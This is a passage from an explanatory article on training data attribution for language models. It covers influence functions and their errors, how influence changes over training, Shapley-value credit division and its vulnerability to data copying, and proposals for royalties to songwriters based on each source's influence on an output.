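The learning rate mattered about as much as the choice of version. Olmo 3 7B was pretrained at a peak rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, which is 600 times the rate that gave 0.67 for Llama. Learning rates aren't directly comparable between models, but long pretraining runs at high rates look like the worst conditions for this kind of estimate. Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that predicts the size of the error for each example without retraining. Its predictions correlated with the true errors at 0.83 to 0.89, so researchers could at least use it to identify which scores to distrust.

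Better estimates of curvature also help. In the tests by Sindlinger and colleagues, K-FAC beat the two simpler methods on all four grammatical patterns, and TrackStar was best on facts. Gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. They cite a 2025 study by Hong and others in which K-FAC and EK-FAC had smaller approximation errors than gradient similarity, but also another comparison in which gradient similarity and EK-FAC often performed equally well. A more accurate Hessian reduces calculation errors, but it can't remove the differences between the formula and retraining that Bae and colleagues identified.

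### Methods that disagree with each other

Retraining large models to check influence estimates takes too much computation, so researchers sometimes compare methods with each other instead. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models*, compared 12 methods from four families, which rely on gradients, the model's internal activity, separate text-embedding models, or shared words. They fine-tuned seven models on five datasets each and scored 1,000 documents for each pairing of model and dataset. One dataset, from DATE-LM, a 2025 benchmark for attribution in language models, contains documents altered to make their sources harder to identify.

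Methods from different families mostly produced unrelated rankings. The correlation between gradient methods and embedding methods was negligible, and this pattern changed little across models. Even within the gradient family, adding a curvature correction substantially changed the overall ranking.

Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only within families of methods. Between families, it exceeded 65% only for methods based on shared words and embeddings. They suggest that agreement on pairs of documents explains why different methods often perform similarly in practical tests. However, their test fits a separate rule for each query, and that rule can reverse a method's order, so two methods can predict each other well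 while ranking the documents in opposite orders.

The study didn't compare the scores with retraining, so its results don't establish which method is right. Embedding and keyword methods measure resemblance, so their scores could legitimately differ from an accurate influence estimate. But the choice of method clearly affects which texts appear influential. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone could choose a method because it supports the claim they want to make, a danger for any payment scheme that leaves the choice open.

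### Acting on the scores

If influence scores correctly predict what examples do, removing the highest-scoring examples should weaken the behaviour and giving them more weight should strengthen it. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested both predictions on four language models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters. The behaviour was declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer. The researchers ranked the fine-tuning examples with EK-FAC, then retrained the models on the data in the same order, with 2.5% of the examples either deleted or given double weight.

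Neither change had a reliable effect. The results were often no better than those for randomly chosen examples and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Trying other weights didn't produce the expected pattern, in which a larger change in weight has a larger effect.

The researchers then kept the selected questions but rewrote the answers as statements declining to respond. One selected example asked for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland. Rewriting these answers made the models decline more often, and rewriting them in the opposite way made the models decline less often. Both effects were larger and lasted longer than those of rewriting randomly chosen examples. The researchers saw a similar contrast between rewriting and reweighting for refusals of unsafe requests.

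The ranking therefore identified examples where a different answer would change the model, but it didn't predict what the existing answers contributed. Part of the failure may come from a mismatch in the test. The scores estimate changes in the probability of a set of example replies, but Luo, Wang and colleagues mainly counted how often the models declined to answer, and a small rise in probability may not change the reply. The result is still a problem for anyone who reads an influence score as an amount, because the score is supposed to predict the effect of deletion.

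## How an example's influence changes during training

Most of the methods described so far use the finished weights to give a training text one score for each output. A text can score near zero even if it mattered a great deal during training. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue that data which helped form an ability may add little once the model has it, and that other data may become useful only later.

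An example's influence on a model is separate from whether the model retains the example's text. A model might retain none of a lyric's wording and still rhyme a little differently because it was trained on that lyric.

### The same text at different steps

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, tie influence to a particular moment. They ask how the query's loss would change if the developer left a text out of the one step that used it and repeated the rest of the run unchanged. Their estimate starts from the unrolling formula and rearranges it to show what later texts do to the influence of earlier ones. For a text $z$ seen at step $s$, it is

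$$I(z) = \eta_s\, g_q^\top g_z \;-\; \eta_s \sum_{z'\ \text{seen later}} \big(g_{z'}^\top g_z\big)\, I(z') .$$

Here $g_z$ is the gradient of the text's loss when the model trained on it, and $g_q$ is the query's gradient at the end of training. The first term is the text's direct effect. The sum reduces this effect for each later text that has a similar gradient and also helps with the query. Wang and colleagues give the example of a text about quantum computing. The more texts on the subject follow it, the more influence it loses, because the later texts could have taught the model the same things.

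Suppose a model trains on 100 texts about one subject, one per step, with a learning rate of 0.1 and every gradient equal to 1. The last text has an influence of 0.1. The one before it has $0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.09$, and so on back, so that each text has 90% of the influence of the one after it and the first has about 0.000003. If the 99 later texts had been about unrelated subjects, with gradients at right angles to the first text's gradient, the first text would have kept its influence of 0.1.

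The ordinary influence function can't distinguish these texts, because it uses only the final weights. Wang and colleagues show that if the weights, curvature and learning rate stay constant, its score for a text roughly equals the text's average influence over all the steps at which it might have appeared. In the example, every text would score 0.01, which is a tenth of the last text's influence and more than 3,000 times the first text's.

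To test their estimate, Wang and colleagues retrained small handwritten-digit classifiers, leaving out one image at a time and keeping the order of the data fixed. For a small convolutional network, the rank correlation between the estimated and actual effects was 0.82 when an image was left out of only the last pass through the data, and 0.68 when it was left out of all ten passes. In a similar test on another small network, estimates from ordinary influence functions had almost no correlation with the results of retraining.

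Those classifiers were trained with plain gradient descent, as the formula assumes. Deng and colleagues tested the same method, the "plain version" of unrolling, on models trained with AdamW, and its correlations for GPT-2 were below 0.5. This matters for the best-known finding from Wang and colleagues, because they also used AdamW to train the model behind it, a Pythia model with 410 million weights. Texts from roughly the first 2,000 steps had very high influence on the model's general predictions. Texts from the long stretch that followed had low influence, and influence rose gradually for texts towards the end of training.

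A plausible cause of the early peak is that gradients start out large and shrink quickly, so later steps don't cancel much of what the first ones did. The late rise is less certain. Wang and colleagues divided each score by the learning rate at that step, which was falling, so the actual effect of late texts would have risen less than their curve, if it rose at all. The rise also disappeared when they continued training a pretrained GPT-2 on the same collection of text.

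### When help turns into harm

Later training can reverse an example's influence as well as shrink it. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) tracked the influence between the same pairs of examples across checkpoints and found that it could change sign.

They used the Bayesian influence function, which needs no inverse Hessian. From each checkpoint, they made many slightly altered copies of the model by taking noisy training steps that stayed close to the original weights, and recorded each copy's loss on both examples. Giving one example more weight should help the model with the other if the two losses tend to rise and fall together, and should hurt if they tend to move in opposite directions.

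Lee and colleagues expected the largest changes when a network moves from one kind of solution to another. Let $p$ be the probability that an altered copy has reached the new solution, and let $a$ and $b$ be the amounts by which the new solution lowers the loss on the two examples. The transition then adds

$$p(1-p)\,ab$$

to the covariance of the two losses. With $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, this is 0.18 when $p$ is 10%, peaks at 0.5 when $p$ is 50%, and returns to zero once the transition is complete. If the new solution is better for one example and worse for the other, $ab$ is negative and the influence may change sign. The prediction rests on a theory that treats training as Bayesian updating, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that its connection to real gradient descent is still incomplete.

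One experiment used a two-layer network that learns the features of eight living things, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. The network first learns to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats. In the first stage, training on the dog helps the network learn the sparrow, because both are animals. When the network begins to separate mammals from birds, training on the dog makes the sparrow harder to learn, because it pulls the network's predictions for the sparrow towards those for a mammal. This harm is greatest while the network is learning that distinction.

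The dog and the cat go through the same reversal later because they share one more category. Lee and colleagues confirmed this by leaving the dog out for only 100 passes through the data at a time. Doing so hurt the model's learning of the cat most around pass 3,000 and helped it most around pass 6,000.

A score from the end of training would not show these changes. Lee and colleagues derived an equation for influence in this network, and one of its factors is the remaining error on the query. Once the network has learned the sparrow, that error is close to zero, and so is the dog's influence. The Bayesian scores closely match the retraining results, but this match is weaker evidence than the equation and the retraining, because the researchers displayed the Bayesian settings that agreed best with retraining.

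One study of language models grouped tokens by their role in the text and averaged the influence between groups. In a Pythia model with 14 million weights, training on opening brackets improved predictions of closing brackets, and vice versa, very early in training. The effect soon began to reverse as the model learned to tell the two apart. The study also examined induction, in which a model predicts that a token will be followed by the same token that followed it earlier in the text. The influence between tokens in such patterns began to grow after about 128 steps, peaked around step 30,000 and then fell. Earlier research had found that the circuit responsible for induction strengthens and weakens on a similar schedule.

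Lee and colleagues tested whether timing matters causally in a model with 3 million parameters. They multiplied the weight of induction tokens by four for 500 steps, at a different point in each run, and kept the starting parameters and data order the same. Adding the extra weight from step 4,000 or 5,000 made the ability appear sooner, but adding it in the earliest stages delayed the ability or prevented it from forming properly. Because the experiment used tiny models and broad groups of tokens, it doesn't establish how often the influence of a single document changes sign.

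Sign changes also complicate methods such as TracIn, which add up an example's effects over the training run. If a text lowers a query's loss by 5 early on and raises it by 5 later, the total is zero. Lee and colleagues accept that such a total may correctly describe the overall effect, but it would hide the text's effect at each stage.

### Literature early, technical text later

Influence on a chosen query is hard to compare across a whole pretraining run, because an early checkpoint may not be able to handle the query at all. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, avoid choosing a query. They measure how far each update moves the model towards the weights it will have at the end. If $\Delta_t$ is the update at step $t$ and $\theta_T$ is the final model, the contribution of the batch is the reduction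 in squared distance:

$$\|\theta_T-\theta_t\|^2 - \|\theta_T-\theta_{t+1}\|^2 \;=\; 2\,\Delta_t^\top(\theta_T-\theta_t) - \|\Delta_t\|^2 .$$

Suppose a model has two weights, now at $(0,0)$, that will finish at $(3,4)$. An update of $(1,0)$ reduces the squared distance to the final weights from 25 to 20, so it contributes 5. An update of $(0,-1)$ instead would increase the squared distance to 34, so it would contribute $-9$. Nishida and colleagues divide a batch's contribution among its texts by treating the optimiser as plain gradient descent, although these models used an adaptive one.

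They applied this to 18 versions of Pythia, each with 154 checkpoints. The versions covered six sizes and included repeated runs with different starting weights or data orders. In the version with 1.4 billion weights, science and computing texts made up a large share of the lowest contributors in the first half of training. Later, their share fell and the share of books and literature grew. Technical texts also became more common among the highest contributors. Towards the end of training, 8% to 10% of all sampled texts moved the model away from its final weights, compared with 1% or less for most of the first half.

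The likely reason is that a model has to learn ordinary language before technical text can teach it much. The examples that contributed little early in training include symbolic logic and web-page code, while one that contributed a lot is a conversation. Earlier work on Pythia found that the models learn basic language skills between steps 1,000 and 10,000 and make most of their gains on other tasks between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Nishida and colleagues note that their results fit this sequence, but they didn't test the explanation by changing the data.

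The pattern also varied with model size. In the two smallest sizes, technical texts became more common among the low contributors towards the end of training, and the highest contributors followed no single pattern across sizes. When the researchers instead measured how each text affected the prediction of unseen science writing, science texts were among the most helpful from early in training. A text can therefore move a model towards its final weights without improving a particular kind of output, or do the reverse.

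The scores depend on which checkpoint counts as the final model. When Nishida and colleagues used the checkpoint from step 140,000 instead of step 143,000, the rankings hardly changed. When they used the one from step 30,000, the new rankings had a correlation of −0.55 with the original ones. Part of that reversal comes from the test's design, because four of the five stretches of training they compared came after step 30,000. A text that moves the model towards its final weights at step 80,000 will often move it away from its step 30,000 weights.

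### Tracing a fine-tuned model back to its pretraining data

Fine-tuning poses a related problem. The output comes from the fine-tuned weights, but the text of interest may have affected the model only during pretraining. The ordinary formula evaluates both at the fine-tuned weights, as if the pretraining text had taken part in the last stage. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, follow the effect through both stages:

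$$\nabla \mathcal{L}(q;\theta_{\text{ft}})^\top \,\big(H_{\text{ft}}+\alpha I\big)^{-1}\, H_{\text{pt}}^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z;\theta_{\text{pt}}) .$$

The last two factors estimate how the text $z$ shifted the pretrained weights $\theta_{\text{pt}}$. The added term, $(H_{\text{ft}}+\alpha I)^{-1}$, estimates how much of that shift reaches the fine-tuned weights $\theta_{\text{ft}}$. It comes from assuming that fine-tuning minimises its own loss plus a penalty, $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\|\theta-\theta_{\text{pt}}\|^2$, for moving away from the pretrained weights.

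Under that assumption, a fraction $\alpha/(h+\alpha)$ of a shift in the pretrained weights survives fine-tuning, where $h$ is the curvature of the fine-tuning loss in the direction of the shift. The whole shift survives if the fine-tuning data don't constrain that direction ($h = 0$), and a tenth survives if $h$ is nine times $\alpha$. The published score leaves out the constant $\alpha$ in the numerator, so it can rank texts but doesn't directly predict a change in loss.

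Developers don't usually train with this penalty. Bao and colleagues add it afterwards to connect the two sets of weights. They measured how far fine-tuning had moved the weights of two models, BLOOMZ-560m and dolly-v2-3b, and found a distance of at most 8% of the size of the pretrained weights. That makes the assumption more plausible, but it doesn't prove that the penalty describes how a change in the starting point would carry through fine-tuning. The formula also relies on the usual assumption that each stage ended at a minimum.

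Bao and colleagues asked BLOOMZ-560m about facts and tested whether the method could find sentences that state them. With light damping, it did better than the single-stage formula, keyword search and gradient similarity. With heavier damping, the influence methods and gradient similarity performed about equally well, because strong damping hides the curvature that distinguishes them. The researchers described even the best results as "far from perfect retrieval". They counted a sentence as a source if it stated the fact, and did not retrain the model to check whether it had learned the fact from that sentence.

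A high score doesn't mean that an article supports the model's answer. In one of Bao and colleagues' examples, Dolly-v2-3b wrote that fortune cookies originated in China, but the highest-scoring Wikipedia article said that they are not a tradition there and described a similar cookie from nineteenth-century Kyoto. Bao and colleagues had also used text similarity to choose which articles to score, which made a relevant result more likely regardless of the influence method.

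SOURCE, which divides training into segments, is an alternative that doesn't need the penalty. According to *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), the segments can be separate training stages with different data and objectives. Bao and colleagues couldn't compare the two methods because no code for SOURCE was available.

### Measuring again after each update

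A developer who wants to keep influence estimates up to date has to save much more than the current model.

| Record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints from every stage | Calculating gradients and curvature close to the moment when the model saw each text |
| The contents and order of the batches | Finding when each text had its effect and which texts came afterwards |
| Learning rates and optimiser settings | Reconstructing the size and direction of each step |
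| A compressed gradient for each text | Avoiding a second pass through the training data |

Deng and colleagues note that replaying the training log is enough to match the batches, their order and the learning rates, but the attribution formula must also follow the optimiser the developer used. The gradients take up the most space. Wang and colleagues needed 171 gigabytes for the Pythia model with 410 million weights, which they had trained on only 1% of the usual data.

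Checkpoints can partly replace the saved gradients. Wang and colleagues suggest treating the gap between two checkpoints as a single step, which is a crude approximation when the gap is 1,000 steps. Nishida and colleagues measured the error from a similar shortcut by rerunning parts of a small Pythia training run and saving every step. The correlation between the approximate and exact contributions was about 0.6 near the start of training, 0.8 after 10,000 steps and 0.95 after 100,000. Closely spaced checkpoints would therefore help developers most early in training, when the weights change fastest.

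When the developer fine-tunes the model or continues its pretraining, the old scores describe weights that are no longer in use. The developer doesn't have to start again, though. Let $v$ be the estimated shift that a lyric caused in the old weights. After an update with $m$ steps, the shift becomes approximately

$$v_{\text{new}} = \left[\prod_{t=1}^{m}(I-\eta_t H_t)\right] v .$$

The product is the same for every old text. Wang and colleagues calculate such products between checkpoints in compressed form, so a developer could calculate one for each update and apply it to all the stored shifts. The developer would also have to recalculate each query's gradient at the new weights and calculate scores for texts that first appeared in the update.

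These estimates would still get worse with each update, because unrolling errors grow with every step after the model saw the text. Occasionally comparing them with real retraining, even on a smaller model, would help the developer judge when to stop carrying the stored shifts forward. Matlin and colleagues recommend such comparisons to separate errors in the estimate from wrong ideas about which data are useful, and suggest logging the checkpoint and method behind each result.

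## Whether one output can be divided among its sources

Influence estimates are noisy and go out of date. Even if a developer knew exactly how any output would change after retraining on any part of the data, each source still might not have a definite share of the output, because several sources can be responsible for it together.

### Three documents that state one fact

Suppose three documents state the year a small bridge opened, and any one of them is enough for a model to learn the date. Retraining without one document changes nothing because the model still learns the date from the other two. Each document's leave-one-out effect is therefore exactly zero, yet retraining without all three removes the fact. This is called overdetermination. *Integrated Influence* (2025) makes the general point that leaving out an example removes only the information unique to it, while information it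 shares with other examples stays in the data.

Suppose each of three documents contains one step of a calculation, and the model needs all three steps to reach the answer. If any one document is removed, the model can't reach the answer, so each document's leave-one-out effect is 100% and the three effects add up to 300%.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide the gains from cooperation, avoids both results. Imagine adding the documents to the training data one at a time and crediting each with the improvement it brings when it joins. A document's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. When any one document is enough, the first to join gets all the credit, and each document comes first in a third of the orders. When all three are necessary, the last to join gets all the credit, which again averages a third each. For $n$ documents,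 the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big] ,$$

where $N$ is the full set of documents and $v(S)$ measures how well a model trained on the subset $S$ does at the chosen task.

| What the model needs | Leave-one-out effects of A, B and C | Shapley values of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 0, 0, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
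| All three | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| A, plus either B or C | 1, 0, 0 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |

The Shapley values in the first two rows are the same, but an author who withdraws a document changes nothing in the first case and destroys the model's ability in the second. A share of one third is therefore not enough to predict what would happen without the document.

Other rules divide the credit differently. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) considers a product of three factors, all equal to 1, which corresponds to the second row. Each factor's Shapley value is 1/3, but another rule with several of the same formal properties gives all the credit to the third factor.

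### Copies, owners and companies

Suppose someone adds 97 copies of the three documents to the training data. The model's answer stays the same, but each of the 100 documents comes first in 1% of the orders, so the original three's combined credit falls from 100% to 3%. If one of the three authors posted all the copies, that author gets 98% of the credit.

*A Marketplace for Data* (2018) gives a minimal example of how copying data can raise a seller's share. Two sellers with identical data get half each, but if one lists the same data twice, it gets two thirds. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) reports an experiment with a real classifier. One party supplied images of the digits 0 and 8, and another supplied images of 2 and 8. The second party then entered copies of its data as if they came from new parties. Its combined Shapley value rose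 with the number of copies, while the honest party's fell. The paper proposes a different measure of the data's value, under which the two sides stayed equal.

Many copies have innocent origins. If 300 web pages quote a famous lyric, dividing the credit by page gives the songwriter's own site one part in 300. A developer could treat all the pages as one source, but would have to decide whether to include a parody or a translation. Removing exact copies before training would also change the shares, even if the model's answers stayed the same.

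Another option is to treat everything one owner supplies as a single source. Each of the three authors then gets a third, however many copies they post. But *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) shows that owners can get round this by splitting their data among subsidiaries, which the paper calls a shell company attack. It proves that splitting raises an owner's expected total if the benefit of extra data tapers off gradually. The paper instead calculates a value for each document and adds up each owner's values. Owners then gain nothing by splitting their data, but every copy counts, so the author with 98 documents gets 98% again.

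*Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) recommends rules that give more weight to what a document adds when much of the other data is already present. One is the Banzhaf value, which averages a document's effect over all subsets of the other documents, weighting each subset equally. In the three-document case, only one of the four subsets of the other two documents lacks the fact, so each document gets a quarter. If one author adds a copy, each of the four documents gets an eighth, so that author still gets a quarter in total.

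However, the other two authors' values have each dropped from a quarter to an eighth, so if a developer pays out a fixed sum in proportion to these values, the copying author's share rises from a third to a half. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) propose royalties in proportion to Shapley values in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*. They acknowledge that research on resisting copies has examined the values themselves, not the ratios that determine the payments.

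Real networks show less extreme versions of the same problem. As in the earlier regression example, the influence scores of near-duplicates can add up to less than the effect of removing them all. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, correct the sum with a term for every pair of examples:

$$\frac1N \nabla f^\top \sum_{i\in S} u_i \;+\; \frac{1}{2N^2}\sum_{i,j\in S} u_i^\top H_f\, u_j .$$

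Here $f$ is the query's loss, $H_f$ is its curvature, $N$ is the number of training examples and $u_i$ is the estimated weight shift for example $i$. In a simple two-class model, similar examples are provably redundant if they have the same label and reinforce each other if their labels differ. On six combinations of small models and datasets, the corrected estimates matched the results of retraining without the group substantially better than the plain sum did.

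The correction improves the estimate for the group, but each pair's term belongs to both examples. The Shapley solution splits it equally between them, though nothing in the network requires that split. Redundancy also makes sources harder to find in practice. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) varied one property of a training corpus at a time and found that redundant documents made attribution methods perform worse.

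### Data Shapley and its axioms

Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, applied the Shapley value to training data and called the result Data Shapley. They stress that data have no universal value under this method, since the result depends on the learning algorithm, the measure of performance and the rest of the data. The usual argument for the Shapley value is that no other rule satisfies all four of these axioms:

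- **Null player:** a document that never makes a difference gets zero.
- **Symmetry:** two documents that always make the same difference get the same value.
- **Linearity:** a document's values for two separate outputs add up to its value for both together.
- **Efficiency:** the values of all the documents add up to what they achieve together.

Leave-one-out satisfies the first three, although Ghorbani and Zou, who present them as conditions for an equitable valuation, reject it for failing them. It does fail efficiency, because three scores of zero don't add up to the value of one learned fact. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, therefore place it among the semivalues, a family of rules that drops the efficiency axiom.

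The case for preferring the Shapley value to leave-one-out therefore rests on efficiency, the requirement that the shares add up to 100%. The grounds for treating efficiency as a principle of fairness are weak. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) lists it among properties that are desirable but that researchers don't generally count as conditions of equity. Someone with a fixed sum to distribute needs efficiency, but requiring it here assumes that an output can be divided completely among its sources, which is the point in dispute.

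The other axioms have critics too. Under symmetry, a pirate site with an exact copy of an article gets as much credit as the author's page, because a model learns the same thing from both. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) proposes relaxing this axiom. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), which is about a model's inputs rather than its training data, quotes game theorists who call the linearity axiom "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two". According to *Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2024), researchers often regard only null player and symmetry as the fairness axioms.

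None of the four depends on who wrote a text first, how much work it took or whether the author agreed to its use. The four make the division consistent, but calling it fair requires a further argument.

### Calculating shares from one training run

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires a separate model for every subset of the sources, which means eight models for three documents and more than a trillion for 40. Ghorbani and Zou estimate the values by sampling random orders of the sources. For each order, they add one source at a time, retrain after each addition, and stop once further sources would barely improve the model. This still takes many training runs and, like datamodels, gives only an average over them.

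In-Run Data Shapley, a method developed by Wang, Mittal and colleagues, avoids retraining. At each training step, it uses gradients to estimate how much each subset of the batch would have lowered the query's loss. It calculates each text's Shapley value from these estimates and adds up the values over the run. The simplest version gives the same scores as TracIn applied at every step. A more accurate version includes curvature, so that similar texts in a batch share credit. When the researchers trained a small GPT-2 model, the simple version added almost no training time, while the more accurate one roughly doubled the training time.

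The method needs the query before training begins, but users generate songs afterwards. The researchers suggest approximating the scores from saved checkpoints instead. Their formulas also assume plain gradient descent, which they use as a stand-in for optimisers such as Adam.

The in-run and retraining versions can also divide credit for the same fact differently. Suppose the model sees the three documents about the bridge at different steps, and one exposure is enough to learn the date. In-Run Data Shapley gives the first document all the credit, because it reduces the loss to zero and leaves nothing for the others to improve. The retraining version gives each document a third. Both results satisfy the four axioms, but for different games, and in the in-run game the random order of the training data determines which document gets the credit.

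### Decisions that come before the calculation

The shares also depend on the comparison model's training data. Suppose a public-domain encyclopaedia also gives the bridge's opening year. If it counts as a fourth source, each document gets a quarter. Wang, Deng and colleagues suggest measuring contributions against a baseline model, which could be trained only on public-domain data. That model could already give the year, so the three original documents would get nothing. Both calculations are correct, but the first divides credit among all the sources, while the second measures what the three documents add to the public-domain data.

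A source's share may also differ between a whole output and one part of it. Suppose a new song's most distinctive line has ten tokens, and an old lyric raised the log-probability of each by 2, for a total of 20. Other texts raised that of each of the song's remaining 90 tokens by 0.5, for a total of 45. The lyric's share is 31% of the song but 100% of the line, which may be the only part a listener recognises. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kowal and others in which scores based on the loss for a whole text led to examples linked to its generic concepts, while scores aimed at a specific trait led more directly to the source of that trait.

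Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, argue that nobody has settled which parts of an output need a source. A newsworthy quotation needs one, for example, but "grass is green" doesn't. Matching text may trace some facts, but it wouldn't work for style. They propose that creators, users and companies negotiate these choices separately for each kind of use.

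Some documents also make an output less likely. If three sources have effects of 6, 4 and −5, the total is 5 and the shares are 120%, 80% and −100%. Wang, Deng and colleagues replace negative values with zero, which would change these shares to 60%, 40% and 0%. Those shares are easier to pay out, but they divide 10 units of credit among sources when their total effect is only 5. Wang, Mittal and colleagues found negative values for about 16% of the training texts in their experiment. Ghorbani and Zou, who valued patient data from 22 British health centres, found that the data from Nottingham had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer.

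### Causing, resembling and supporting

People use "attribution" for at least three relations between a source and an output: the source may have helped cause the output, may resemble it, or may support what it claims. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, call causal attribution "contributive" and supporting attribution "corroborative", and treat an exact match in wording as a separate test. Dividing credit is a problem only for causes. Each of the three documents about the bridge can fully support the answer, so support doesn't have to be divided among them.

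OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, finds resemblance. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, explain how it searches the 4.6 trillion training tokens of an open model:

1. Before anyone uses the tool, software sorts every position in the training data by the text that follows it, so that a phrase can be looked up as in a dictionary.
2. For each position in the model's reply, the tool finds the longest passage that also occurs word for word in the training data.
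3. It keeps the passages that are longest and contain the rarest words.
4. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage and ranks them by keyword similarity to the whole conversation.

The tool takes about 4.5 seconds to process a typical reply. In one example, a model wrote a story in Tolkien's style, and the tool matched the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" to fan fiction about hobbits. The match doesn't establish that the model learned the phrase there, and Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating matches as causes of a reply or as evidence supporting it.

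A search for exact wording can also miss the real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested this by renaming the variables in code snippets and searching for the originals. OLMoTrace, which looks for exact matches, did well on snippets of seven tokens but much worse than a fingerprinting method on snippets longer than 15, because each new name broke up the match. The text it matches may also not be the part of the output that matters. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace to trace a model's moral judgements and found 86% of the copied tokens in the model's intermediate reasoning and only about 1% in its decisions.

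A training text also seems able to influence an output it doesn't resemble. Wang, Mittal and colleagues took a Wikipedia text about a musician from their training data and scored it against a newly written story about a violinist with almost no wording in common. Among about 320,000 training texts, the Wikipedia text ranked around 142nd by In-Run Data Shapley and 292nd by an influence function, but only about 20,900th by keyword search. These ranks don't measure the size of the effect, which could be a tiny share of the total.

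Unlike all of these, retrieval-augmented generation looks up documents when the user asks a question, adds them to the model's input and can cite them in the answer. Anyone who runs the system can test whether a cited page mattered by removing it and asking again, which takes seconds and requires no new training run. But if the model also learned the fact in training, the answer may stay the same, and the page and the training data are then in the same position as the three documents. The cited page can still support the answer, even if it appeared after the model was trained.

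### A recited lyric and a worked calculation

These ambiguities matter much less when a model recites a famous lyric almost word for word. If all copies of the song count as one source, removing them would probably stop the model from reciting it, while removing any other song would change very little. Leave-one-out, the Shapley value and text matching should then all identify the same song. Dividing the credit among its copies is still arbitrary, but that matters little if one person owns the rights.

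General reasoning is harder to trace to particular sources. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights. The researchers gave each model 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematics problems, and used EK-FAC to rank 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on each answer. The next table shows how often the answer to a question appeared among the 500 most influential documents.

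| Model | Factual questions | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion weights | 30% | 0% |

For mathematics, the influential documents often showed a method instead. Code or formulas for calculating the slope of a line appeared among the 100 most influential documents for 16 of 20 slope problems with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced the answer to one problem also tended to influence answers to others of the same type, while the influential documents mostly differed from one factual question to another. Individual documents usually had less influence on a mathematics answer than on a factual one, after adjusting for how much information each answer contained.

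Ruis and colleagues found that, for the larger model, the top-ranked documents held a slightly greater share of the total positive influence on mathematics problems than on factual questions. This is some evidence that influence on reasoning is less evenly spread, but the researchers say the difference could be noise, and in the most concentrated case the top document had nothing to do with the problem.

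The two findings are compatible because one concerns the size of each document's influence and the other concerns its share of the total. Suppose the top 100 documents contribute 20 of 100 units of influence on a factual answer but 3 of 10 units on a mathematics answer. Their share rises from 20% to 30%, so converting influence into shares would give them more credit for the mathematics answer, even though they influenced it much less.

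The 5 million documents were only a sample of the pretraining data, and the calculation left out fine-tuning. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models might instead rely on a few rare documents missing from the sample. They consider this unlikely, partly because many of the intermediate answers were in the sample but did not rank highly.

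## Royalties based on what influenced each output

A streaming service pools its subscription revenue and divides part of it among songs according to how often people play them, as NPR's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026) explains. Some researchers, companies and songwriters' societies want AI music services to divide money in a similar way, based on how much each training song influenced the output. If an old lyric accounted for 2% of the influence on a generated song, and the service set aside $100 for that song's sources, the lyric's writer would get $2.

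Royalties of this kind are attractive because creators' income would grow along with the AI company's. STIM, the Swedish society that collects royalties for songwriters and publishers, argues that training data create value when the model is trained, when access to it is sold, and when generated songs earn money on other services. It concludes that rights holders should be paid in proportion to what their works contributed.

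The argument for paying by output needs four premises:

1. Each source has a definite share in an output.
2. Someone can estimate that share accurately enough to pay by it.
3. The estimates are stable, and outsiders can check them.
4. Paying by the estimates works better than a simpler rule.

A source's share of an output depends on how the calculation treats copies, what information the comparison model already contains and which rule divides joint effects, so it isn't a definite quantity like a song's number of plays. The usual proposal is to settle these choices by contract, which is reasonable for the people who sign. Venable (2026), a law firm, points out that music markets already run on samples, proxies, reporting thresholds and negotiated rules. But a contract gives a songwriter who didn't sign it no reason to accept the resulting share, because that share is negotiated and not a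 fact about the song.

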